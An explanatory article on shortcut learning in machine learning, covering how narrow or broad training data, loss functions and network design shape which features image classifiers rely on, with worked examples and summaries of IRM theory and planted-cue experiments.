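# How the Breadth of Training Data Changes the Features a Model Relies On

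## What features and narrow training distributions are

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. An image classifier, for instance, takes in a photograph's pixels and outputs a label. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its labels match the ones people gave to a collection of photographs. Nobody specifies which properties of a photograph the classifier should use. Which ones it uses depends on the training procedure and, to a large degree, on what the collection contains. If the collection covers only a narrow range of situations, the classifier can score well using properties that go with the right label only in those situations.

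The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), in which a neural network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training pictures stand in green pastures, and most of the camels stand in deserts. The network does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it uses only the color of the landscape, classifying green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels.

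The cow-and-camel example is a thought experiment, although writers often credit it to a real study, *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). That paper's evidence for the example is three photographs of cows and the labels that a commercial tagging service gave them. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but no animal, and for another seaside picture they included "mammal" but not "cow". Three photographs prove little, but other work points the same way. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes a trained model that recognises a cow on grass but does poorly on a cow at home. There is also some support for the camel half of the example. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) found that in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small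 labelled images, camels appear in deserts more often than kangaroos do.

### Features, core features and shortcuts

A feature is a property of the input that a model computes and can use for its output. The greenness of a picture is one, and so is the presence of a hump. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define the term as broadly as possible: any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number. Write the answer $y$ as $+1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and scale the feature so that its average is zero and its variance one. The feature is then predictive, or "useful" in their wording, if

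$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho$$

for some $\rho$ above zero. In words, the feature tends to be high for cows and low for camels. (A feature that runs the other way becomes useful once one flips its sign.)

The average in that formula is taken over a particular distribution, so the same feature can score differently on different distributions. The training distribution is the range of inputs and answers from which the training examples come, together with their frequencies. Greenness scores high on the collection of pastures and deserts, but it scores zero on a collection in which cows and camels stand on grass equally often.

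A core feature is one whose link with the right answer holds across all the situations of interest. A shortcut predicts the answer on the training distribution but fails in other situations of interest. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on which situations are of interest. Greenness won't help a farmer tell whether the animal in a photo of one green field is a cow or an escaped camel, but it might work quite well for a picture editor sorting stock photographs. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, complain that researchers who call a correlation spurious (roughly, a shortcut) rarely say which situations they have in mind. The complaint is fair, because any rule will be reversed in some conceivable distribution.

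### What training rewards, and what a test can reveal

Training lowers an average. For each example a loss function $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from the given answer, and the procedure changes the model's internal numbers so as to reduce

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $f$ now stands for the whole model and $n$ for the number of examples. Nothing in this sum refers to the reason why a feature predicts the answer. As Ilyas and colleagues put it, "a tail" or "ears" are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

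Often several features would make the sum equally low, and then something besides the data determines which one the learner uses. A learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well is its inductive bias. In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit this data: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would use shape, but the network, in which every unit was connected to every pixel, used location. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have used this shortcut,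 so the choice depended on the learner's design as well as on the pictures.

The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing once the experimenters broke the link between shape and location. The second check is an out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs from situations that the training distribution did not cover. The first is an ordinary test, in which researchers split one collection at random, train on one part and test on the other. Any shortcut in the training part is then also in the test part, at about the same strength, so a rule that uses the shortcut scores as well as the intended rule. Adding more test pictures from the same source makes the score more precise but doesn't help show which rule the network uses. Arjovsky and colleagues add that shuffling also discards evidence, because once pictures from two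 countries are mixed, researchers can no longer see that the link between cows and grass was stronger in one country than in the other.

An ordinary test can greatly understate how often a model will fail on new kinds of data, though the amount varies. Beery and colleagues also studied pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, at twenty sites in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten sites and tested it on pictures from other days at those sites and from nine new sites. It mislabelled 19% of the pictures from familiar sites and 41% from new ones. The mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so that is probably not the cause. Background seems a likely cause, but it may not be the only one. When the researchers cropped each picture to the animal, both error rates fell by more than half, to 8% and just under 20%, but the ratio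 between them did not shrink. *WildIng* (2026) still uses pictures from this study, *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, to test models across regions.

The problem also occurs outside image recognition. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) trained a model to predict which of two search algorithms would do better on a given mathematical problem. Both algorithms only compare values, so stretching a problem's scale without changing the order of its values does not affect their behaviour and should not have changed the model's predictions. The model's $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) was 0.85 on ordinary test problems but 0.23 on stretched ones. A second model, restricted to features that stretching cannot alter, scored 0.45 on both, so choosing by the ordinary test would have meant picking the model that did worse on stretched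 problems.

### Where the idea comes from

The current use of "shortcut learning" goes back to a 2020 article by Geirhos and colleagues. They grouped under one name failures that researchers had already treated separately, under labels such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner). In one of their examples, rats appeared to tell colours apart in a maze despite their poor colour vision, but they were smelling the paint.

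Researchers agree on the name "shortcut" but not on its definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, list three definitions: a feature that fails when the distribution changes, one whose link with the answer is not causal, or one that a tiny change to the input can disrupt. The definition given above belongs to the first group, but definitions within that group also differ. Tanaka and colleagues require that in training the shortcut carry information about the answer that the core feature lacks. Taken literally, this excludes the stars and moons, where shape alone determined every answer but the network relied on location anyway. Li and colleagues instead define a shortcut by the model's behaviour on pairs of examples that share one feature and differ in the other. This includes the stars and moons, but it is very broad.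 They prove that, if a core feature exists, any model with an accuracy above zero and below 100% has some shortcut relative to that feature.

### Four meanings of "more data"

The natural remedy for a narrow collection is more data, but the phrase can mean at least four things. For the cows and camels they would be:

1. More examples of the same kind: another million cows in pastures and camels in deserts.
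2. More distinct situations: cows in barns, on beaches, in snow, at a market.
3. A wider range of values for each property: animals near and far, at noon and at dusk, on ground of every shade.
4. Properties that vary independently of one another: cows on sand as often as camels, and camels on grass as often as cows.

Breadth means the second, third and fourth of these, not the number of examples. The fourth is the least familiar, and a collection can be rich in the others without it. For example, alpine meadows, Irish fields and Dutch polders are distinct situations with many shades of green, but a classifier trained on cows from all of them could still rely on greenness if the camels were all pictured in the desert. Conversely, a collection with only two backgrounds can make the animal fully independent of the background. Training then no longer rewards the use of greenness, though the classifier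 might still fail on snow.

Partial independence may not be enough. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two sets of photographs, one with 80% of its cows in pastures and the other with 90%. The difference between the sets is a sign that the pasture is not part of what makes a cow, but a learner that pools them still finds grass a good predictor and may go on using it. (They also give a version of the problem in numbers, with two measured variables instead of an animal and a landscape.)

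Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. The camera-trap results support this on a small scale. Accuracy on cropped pictures from new sites was 80.6% when training used a quarter of the available pictures from each training site, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. More pictures did help somewhat, since species with more training pictures had lower error at new sites as well as familiar ones. But by a loose fit across species, it took about 10,000 training pictures of an animal to reach the error rate at new sites that 500 gave at familiar ones.

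In the same experiment, Beery and colleagues also varied the number of training sites from two to ten, and performance at new sites stayed about the same. This suggests that adding more situations does not always help. They expected the gap in performance between training sites and new sites to narrow with many more than ten. Performance may also have stayed the same because each site had its own mix of species, so adding sites did little to separate the animals from their backgrounds, but the experiment did not test this.

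### Features that people do not use

A model may rely on something that a person would not because the person cannot perceive it. Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary image collections are full of such features. They focus on non-robust features, which are predictive features whose link with the answer can be reversed by a change to the input too small for people to notice. They use these to explain adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) identifies an exception, a class of adversarial examples that do not directly use such features and look more like blind spots of one particular trained model. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) found that image models also encode how a camera took a picture and how software processed it afterwards, sometimes through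 traces that no viewer could see, and that these traces can affect the models' predictions about what the picture shows.

Other features are plainly visible, but people overlook them. *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) recounts that 15–20% of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of labelled photographs, carry a watermark, and that classifiers used it to recognise horses. Geirhos and colleagues retell the case of a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others.

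People notice other features but judge them irrelevant, such as the pasture behind a cow. These judgements are less certain than they seem. Bell and Wang cite a study of ImageNet, the standard large image collection, which called flowers spurious for recognising insects because a flower is not part of an insect. But a naturalist might well use the flower as a hint when identifying an insect in a blurry photograph.

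A person who overlooks a watermark in an image can recognize it as irrelevant once someone points it out. A pixel pattern too faint to see can be found only with an experiment or an instrument.

A feature that people ignore may still generalise. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers on spurious correlations. In 44% of them, the objection was that a correlation would not carry over to new data, and in 18% it was that a human would not use it. In their example, the range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, and few people would judge the tide by how bright the night is, but the relation is stable and a model could predict one from the other reasonably well. This correlation is a shortcut if the term covers any non-causal relation, but not if it covers only relations that fail to generalise, at least as long as the model isn't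 used on cloudy nights.

Non-robust features are harder to classify. Ilyas and colleagues show that they generalise to new images from the same source, so they are not accidents of the training sample, but this doesn't establish whether they generalise to images from other sources. A feature isn't guaranteed to be general just because people use it. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also recognise objects faster in the settings where they expect them, though they cope much better than networks when the expected setting is missing.

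## Why a narrow distribution leaves the choice of features open

If every cow in a training collection stands on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on the animal's shape and a rule based on the ground have the same training loss, and so does any average of the two. Only cows on sand or camels on grass could distinguish these rules, and the collection contains neither, so the learner's inductive bias determines which rule it learns, as it did with the stars and moons.

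Exact ties are probably rare. More often one feature predicts somewhat better than another, and the training loss then favours the better predictor, which is not necessarily the core feature.

### Two cues and a share of random backgrounds

Suppose a collection of pictures has as many cows as camels, and that shape and background each point to one of the two animals. Shape points to the right animal in 90% of the pictures, because some animals stand half behind a bush, and background does so in 95%. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the class. Among the cows, shape is then right equally often on grass and on sand, and the same is true among the camels. A learner that can use only one cue will be more accurate with background.

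A learner that can use both does best by adding up the evidence. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the shape points to a cow and $-1$ if it points to a camel, and let $b$ be the same for the background. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid s,b)}{P(\text{camel}\mid s,b)} = s\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} + b\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.20\,s + 2.94\,b.$$

The weight of each cue is its log-odds, the logarithm of how many times it is right for each time it is wrong. Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a weighted sum, finds these weights given enough examples. When the cues disagree, the background determines the label because its weight is 2.94 and the shape's is 2.20. The learner labels a cow on sand as a camel even if the cow's shape is clear.

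This is the best policy on the training distribution. Tanaka and colleagues illustrate its drawback with a diagram of two models tested on data in which the irrelevant feature's link with the class is reversed. The model that gets every training point right gets every test point wrong, while the model that gets two training points wrong gets every test point right.

Now replace a share $w$ of the collection with pictures whose backgrounds are random, so that half the cows and half the camels in them stand on grass. Shape is still right 90% of the time. Background is right in

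$$0.95\,(1-w) + 0.5\,w = 0.95 - 0.45\,w$$

of the pictures, which is less than 90% once $w$ exceeds one ninth, or about 11%.

| Share of random backgrounds | Background is right | Weight of background | Weight of shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 | 2.20 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 86% | 1.82 | 2.20 |
| 50% | 72.5% | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| 80% | 59% | 0.36 | 2.20 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 | 2.20 |

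A learner that uses only one cue switches from background to shape when 11% of backgrounds are random. If a learner combines the two cues, broader training data gradually lowers the weight it gives to the background shortcut, but that weight reaches zero only when every background is random.

With half the backgrounds random, the model follows a clear shape whenever shape and background disagree. The background's remaining weight then affects only the model's confidence, which is 96% for a cow shape on grass and 77% for a cow shape on sand. But suppose the model can also tell when an animal is half hidden, and that for such animals the shape indicates the correct animal only 70% of the time. The shape then has a weight of 0.85, less than the background's 0.97, so the model again classifies a half-hidden cow on sand as a camel.

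### More pictures, and pictures from separate sources

More pictures from the same distribution do not change these weights. In a thousand pictures from the original collection, the background is right about 950 times and wrong about 50 times. In a million, it is right about 950,000 times and wrong about 50,000 times, so the ratio is still 19 to 1. The learner only gets a more precise estimate of the background's accuracy, with a standard error that falls from about 0.7 percentage points to about 0.02. In the case of an exact tie, a million more pictures would still not include a cow on sand.

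The calculation also assumed that the learner could not tell the original pictures from the ones with random backgrounds, but it often can. For example, the two sets may come from different cameras, and image models encode traces of the camera, as the previous section described. If half the pictures have random backgrounds, a learner that recognises the source can follow the background in the original set and the shape in the new one. It would be right 92.5% of the time, against 90% for a learner that always follows shape. Training therefore favours keeping the background shortcut for the original set, and the learner will still label a cow on sand a camel if the photograph comes from the original camera. Preventing this requires making the new pictures indistinguishable from the old ones except in the link between animal and background, or breaking that link within each source.

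### How many environments a linear model needs

Knowing the source can also help remove a shortcut, if the training method uses it that way. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues, takes data from several labelled environments, such as countries, and searches for a representation for which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. If the best weight for the background is 2.94 in one country and 0.97 in another, no single weight is best in both, so the representation has to leave the background out.

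IRM can fail when there are several spurious features, because a combination of them may look stable even though each one varies. Suppose that in pictures of cows, greenness averages 2 and brightness averages 1 in one country, while the averages are 1 and 2 in another. Pictures of camels have the same averages with opposite signs, and the spread is the same everywhere. Each feature is more reliable in one country than in the other, but their sum is equally reliable in both, averaging 3 for cows, so IRM may keep it. Adding a third country, where both features average 1 for cows, shows that the sum is not stable, because it averages 2 there. No other combination of the two features is equally reliable in all three countries either.

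*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) turned this reasoning into a theorem. In its model, each input is a mixture of core features and $d_e$ environmental features, and the link between the environmental features and the label varies across environments. Every feature is normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label, and both the mixing and the representation are linear. The learner has unlimited examples from each of $E$ environments. If $E > d_e$, then apart from degenerate cases, every solution that meets the IRM condition ignores the environmental features. If $E \leq d_e$ and the environments differ enough from one another, some solution meets the condition while using environmental features and has a lower training error than the best predictor that uses only core features, so IRM favors it.

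The example with the countries shows why the threshold exists. Each environment adds one equation that a stable-looking combination has to satisfy, and $d_e$ features provide only $d_e$ unknowns. An environment that duplicates an existing one adds no new equation, so two hundred similar pastures count as one. The theorem already assumes unlimited examples from each environment, so if there are too few environments, collecting more data from them doesn't help.

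The error can be large when there are few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor that uses no core features can beat the best core predictor in every training environment where the environmental features are informative enough. For images, they expect far more environmental features than environments.

Arjovsky and colleagues were more hopeful. Their own theorem required the number of environments to grow with the number of parameters in the representation, but two were often enough in their experiments. They suggested that in such problems only the core feature gives matching predictions in both environments. This result is compatible with the theorem, since a problem with one spurious feature needs only two environments.

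How widely the count applies depends on the assumptions. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) obtains the same threshold, more environments than spurious dimensions, with a different objective and without assuming bell-curve distributions or two classes, although its model is still linear. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example where a linear version of IRM misses the invariant predictor even with infinitely many training environments, and instead learns one that does worse in new environments than a predictor from ordinary training. The count also doesn't apply to ordinary training, which pools the environments and so keeps some weight on any shortcut that still predicts the label on average.

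For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues doubt that counting environments is the right approach. They construct a more extreme version of the learner that recognises where an input came from. Their predictor ignores the environmental features for inputs close to any of the training environments and uses them everywhere else. With 100 environmental features, and one of the theorem's constants set to 2, it differs from the ideal predictor on fewer than four training inputs in a million. In a sufficiently distant environment, it uses the environmental features on nearly every input. If their link with the label is reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time, apart from a small correction.

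The construction proves that such a predictor exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but it doesn't prove that training would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues see a remedy in training environments that cover the range of possible environments, but they add that ordinary training could then be expected to do just as well as IRM.

### When the core feature is always right

In the cases so far, the shortcut either matched the core feature in training or added information to it. In many tasks it does neither. A person's hair colour in a photograph fully determines whether the label "blond" applies, but classifiers trained to recognise blond hair also use the person's gender. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked why this happens when a model could reach zero loss with the core feature alone.

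They built a minimal version of the problem. Each input has 300 numbers. One is the core feature, which always equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$. Another is the shortcut, which is ten times as large and has the same sign as the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut had the label's sign only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. It scored about 90% on test examples where the shortcut matched the label's sign and about 30% on the rest.

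Many settings of the weights classify all the training examples correctly. With the usual logarithmic loss, gradient descent moves towards the setting with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. The margin is the model's output multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the model is right. Reaching a margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the core feature alone, but only 0.1 on the shortcut, because the shortcut is ten times as large.

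The shortcut gets about 100 of the 1,000 examples wrong, and the model corrects these by memorising their noise. To do this, it can set the weights on the noise inputs to the sum of those 100 examples' noise patterns, each multiplied by its label. Each of the 100 then matches its own pattern in the sum, which raises its margin in proportion to the number of noise inputs. The other 900 examples have unrelated noise, so their margins shift only in proportion to the square root of that number. With enough noise inputs, the shortcut plus memorised noise needs smaller weights overall than any solution that relies mainly on the core feature.

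Puli and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability when the shortcut fails on fewer than a tenth of the examples, the number of inputs is large relative to the number of those failures, and the shortcut is large enough in scale. The proof does not require the model to have more parameters than examples, a condition researchers had often named as a cause of shortcut learning. Puli and colleagues also report similar shortcut dependence in neural networks trained on this task.

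Narrow data therefore cannot be the whole cause of shortcut learning. The best possible predictor on this training distribution ignores the shortcut, and the training set contains about a hundred counterexamples to it. The model relies on the shortcut because of the loss and gradient descent. Puli and colleagues tested this by changing the loss while keeping the data the same. Their loss functions penalise margins above a certain size, which pushes all the examples towards the same margin. In the linear task with fewer inputs than examples, a model with exactly equal margins must rely on the core feature alone.

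The change helped on real data but did not solve the problem. The researchers measured accuracy on the worst-scoring group of examples, such as land birds pictured on water. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, this accuracy rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%, depending on the loss function. For hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, it rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. These figures are averages of two runs each, and results for the ordinary CelebA models varied a lot. The new losses also did better than ordinary training when the researchers tuned all the methods without information about the shortcut.

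The narrow distribution still matters because it makes the shortcut predictive. If the shortcut agreed with the label only half the time, a model would gain nothing by using it, and the theorem covers only shortcuts that are right more than 90% of the time. Once the shortcut is predictive, the learner's bias determines how much the model uses it, even when another feature predicts the label perfectly.

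In this task, unlike in the two-cue example, more examples of the same kind should eventually help. The shortcut can outweigh the core feature in the final solution only if the noise weights raise the margin of every counterexample at once. For random noise, that becomes unlikely once there are more than about twice as many counterexamples as noise inputs, which here means roughly 600 counterexamples, or 6,000 training examples in all. Because the core feature is always right in this task, the shortcut is useful only if the model can memorise the counterexamples, and enough data prevent that. When the core feature is right only 90% of the time, the shortcut still helps predict the label however many examples there are.

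### Which feature the network learns first

In the task of Puli and colleagues, both features are equally simple, and the network relies on the shortcut because it is larger. Shortcuts are often also simpler than core features, and networks tend to learn simpler features sooner. Puli and colleagues object that this describes only the start of training and does not explain why the network fails to pick up the better feature later. Theory from 2026 addresses this objection.

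*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a small neural network whose inputs are all $+1$ or $-1$. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, a rule known as exclusive-or (XOR), so neither input predicts the label alone. The third input is a shortcut that agrees with the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining inputs are noise. The network is trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples.

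Early in training both features grow exponentially, but the shortcut gets a much larger push at the start. The network soon classifies most examples correctly by the shortcut alone. The loss on those examples is then close to zero, and because the loss drives learning, the XOR feature almost stops growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as the number of inputs increases, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and zero where it is wrong. This happens even when the network has enough examples to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

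The proof requires the share of counterexamples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough fixed share of counterexamples, however, the network learned XOR later in training and eventually classified both groups correctly. Some of its units responded to XOR, while others kept responding to the shortcut. A feature can therefore remain in a network after it has stopped determining the answers.

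LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse an idealised network with a single unit, which connects their result to the two-cue example. The shortcut grows until its contribution to the output equals $\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, its log-odds, which is again 2.94 for a shortcut that is right 95% of the time. From then on the core feature grows at the rate

$$2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}.$$

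This is about 0.09 when 1% of the examples are counterexamples and 0.28 when 5% are. This small increase in counterexamples can therefore make the core feature emerge about three times as fast, while the shortcut still predicts well.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) also proves that, in a simplified model where the network behaves almost linearly, it learns the spurious feature faster early in training. Neither result covers the large networks used in practice.

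Li and colleagues instead described training as an evolutionary game. Each training example is a player with two strategies: to push the network's weights mainly towards the core feature or mainly towards the shortcut. Its payoff is the fall in its own loss after an update. The strategy with the higher payoff spreads each round, and players occasionally switch at random. The game has two states in which no player gains by switching alone, one where all players follow the core feature and one where all follow the shortcut.

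Which state prevails in the long run depends on how the examples are grouped. Li and colleagues prove that, as random switches become rare, the population ends up with the shortcut if every update uses the whole training set. If each update uses a small random batch, the population ends up with the core feature, provided that there are enough examples and that the core strategy yields more once every example uses it. The likely reason is that the core strategy yields little when most examples use the shortcut, but some small batches happen to contain mostly examples that use the core feature, and in those batches it yields a lot.

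Li and colleagues make the strong assumptions that the network already contains two separate subnetworks, one for each feature, and that each example's influence on them keeps a fixed direction. They acknowledge that their random grouping only approximates real batches, and that a network may not recover if it learns too much of the shortcut early.

Their experimental support is modest. They trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a colour that matched the class 90% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary test data was 97.10% when each update used the whole training set and 98.06% when each used a batch of 128 examples. Colour alone would give 90%, so both networks must have used the digits to a large extent, but an ordinary test is a poor measure of how much they also used colour. The gradients, which are the directions in which individual examples pushed the weights,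 are more direct evidence. At the end of training, they still separated by colour in the network trained on the whole set at once and by digit in the one trained in batches of 128.

Li and colleagues' result is compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that training in batches leads to the shortcut, because the conditions differ. The proof concerns large batches, a limited training time and a vanishing share of counterexamples, while Li and colleagues describe the long run and assume from the start that a subnetwork for the core feature exists. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept the share of counterexamples fixed and trained for longer, their simulated networks also came to use the core feature.

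## Experiments that plant or isolate predictive features in images

In the theoretical examples, researchers constructed the data, so they knew every feature in it. Photographs contain an unknown number of predictive features, and researchers can't tell from a network's accuracy which ones it uses. Experimenters have dealt with this by planting a cue in the images or by building new training sets that keep only some of the existing features.

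### One pixel among 50,176

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, planted cues in CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and horses. They enlarged each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and replaced one pixel with another whose position and colour depended on the class, with some random variation. Airplanes, for example, might have a reddish dot near the top left and horses a bluish one near the middle. The rest of the picture stayed the same, so a network could still have learned the shapes of airplanes and horses.

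In two other versions, the cue was noise spread over a greyscale picture. One kind turned between 3% and 6% of the pixels black or white, and the exact share depended on the class. The other made all the pictures in a class brighter or darker by roughly the same amount. People find it hard to tell the noise patterns of different classes apart.

The researchers trained two standard convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, and tested them on new pictures that had the cue for their own class, the cue for another class, or no cue. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the right cue. Without a cue, it fell close to the 10% expected from guessing, although the objects were still in full view. ResNet-101 did somewhat better when the missing cue was the single pixel. When a picture had another class's pixel or black and white specks, accuracy was at or below chance because the networks tended to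 predict the cue's class.

With the brightness noise, networks unexpectedly did worse on pictures with no noise than on pictures with another class's noise. Pictures without noise were unlike anything in the training set, which may itself have lowered accuracy. Removing a cue therefore doesn't always cleanly measure how much a network relies on it, and swapping in another class's cue is a useful second check.

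Standard regularisation did not change the pattern of results. Malhotra and colleagues tried weight decay, which penalises large weights; dropout, which switches off random units during training; and batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals. Their failure is not very surprising, because people mostly use these methods to stop a network from fitting accidents of individual training examples, and the planted pixel was in every picture.

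Training on normal pictures first did not protect the networks either. Those in the main experiments had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. In a further experiment, VGG-16 learned unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures to almost 90% accuracy and then continued training on pictures with the pixel. Afterwards it scored 0% when the pixel pointed to another class and close to 10% when there was no pixel, so it had lost most of its ability to recognize the objects. In another experiment, only three of the ten classes had the pixel. The network learned the other seven from their normal appearance, again with nearly 90% accuracy, but still relied on the pixel for those three. Without the pixel, its accuracy on them fell below chance, probably because the pictures then resembled those of the other seven classes.

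Relying on the pixel fit the training data, because the networks could reach only about 90% accuracy on unaltered pictures but nearly 100% with the pixel. As in the two-cue example with cows and camels, the better predictor had the larger influence. The experiment rules out a built-in preference for shape strong enough to outweigh a slightly better cue.

Malhotra and colleagues also varied the share of training pictures that had the pixel. When 90% of them had it, VGG-16 scored about 70% on pictures without the pixel, compared with near chance when every training picture had it. When 70% had it, accuracy was still below the roughly 90% reached by a network trained on unaltered pictures. Weight decay lowered accuracy here.

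Leaving the pixel out of a tenth of the pictures was thus enough for the network to learn a good deal about the objects. But the test used only pictures without the pixel, so a network could do well on it and still rely on the pixel whenever there is one. The share of pictures with the pixel also never went below 70%, so the experiment does not show how rare such a cue could be before a network stops learning it.

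Changing the network had a larger effect than regularisation. The researchers replaced the first layer of VGG-16, which normally learns its own filters, with 64 fixed Gabor filters. These respond to edges and bars of a particular angle and width, much as cells early in the visual cortex do. The single pixel and the specks no longer affected accuracy much when the pictures were kept at their original 32 by 32 pixels and the filters were tuned to patterns that repeat at intervals of at least four or five pixels. The brightness noise still affected accuracy, though less than before. The fixed filters also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. The training data were as narrow as before, so the improvement came entirely from a different inductive bias, which helped because these cues were too fine for the filters to pick up.

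### How easily a network can extract a feature

The planted pixel predicted the class very well, and its fixed colour and nearly fixed position may also have made it easy for a network to pick up. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated these two properties in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by building datasets in which they could vary each one alone. They call the properties predictivity and availability. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

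Each example starts from two numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The core feature's sign matches the label in 90% of examples, and the shortcut's sign matches it in 90% or fewer. The researchers multiply each number by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and add the results to get the model's input. To make the shortcut more available, they multiply it by a larger factor, which makes it larger in the input without changing how well it predicts the label.

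Even an ideal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, as it would of the background in the case of the cows and camels. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured the shortcut bias as a difference,

$$\text{bias} = \text{reliance}_{\text{model}} - \text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}},$$

where reliance is higher the more closely a classifier's decisions follow the shortcut rather than the core feature. They calculated it on a grid of 900 test points that included every combination of the two features, so it also covered cases in which the features disagreed.

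When both features predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even though it was less predictive than the core feature. In one setting, the shortcut was correct 85% of the time but was 64 times as large as the core feature, and the bias towards it grew as the researchers added layers.

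Linear models had little bias of this kind, but a single hidden layer with a non-linear activation function (which lets a network compute more than a weighted sum) was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also prove, for an approximation to very wide two-layer networks, that availability causes this bias in networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, but not in linear networks. The proof assumes that the examples of each class lie close together.

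Puli and colleagues' linear model, by contrast, depended heavily on an oversized shortcut. The results probably differ because their model could use noise to memorise the examples where the shortcut failed, whereas each input here mixes just two features and has nothing to memorise. A network can therefore come to rely too heavily on an oversized shortcut through at least two mechanisms, only one of which needs non-linear units.

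Hermann and colleagues also found this effect in images. They drew a circle and a square on each picture and used the colours of the two shapes as the predictive features. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the network in the pixel study, relied more on the circle when it was larger relative to the square. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the model was biased towards the circle even if the square was the better predictor. The researchers suggest that backgrounds may influence classifiers so much partly because they fill more of a picture than the object does.

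Availability depends on more than size, since Malhotra and colleagues' networks relied on a single pixel. That pixel was an almost perfect predictor, which made up for its size, and a fixed spot of colour may be easy for a convolutional network to detect. Availability also matters for the effect of broader data, because the 11% threshold calculated earlier, at which a one-cue learner switches from background to shape, assumed that both cues were equally available. If the background is much easier to extract, a network may keep using it after it has become the worse predictor, and the training set would need more counterexamples to make it switch to shape.

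### Learning several features from the same pictures

A network that stops at the first good predictor leaves others unused. Methods for "rich feature learning" aim to extract all the helpful features, so that a model can use another when one fails. *Rich feature learning via diversification* compares such methods with ordinary training and attributes their better out-of-distribution results to the diversity of the features they learn. It defines rich features as both informative and different from one another. It also introduces DOREEN, a method based on this definition, and reports that it learns richer features and does better out of distribution. But if two features always occur together in training, such a method may learn both without identifying which will stay predictive on other data.

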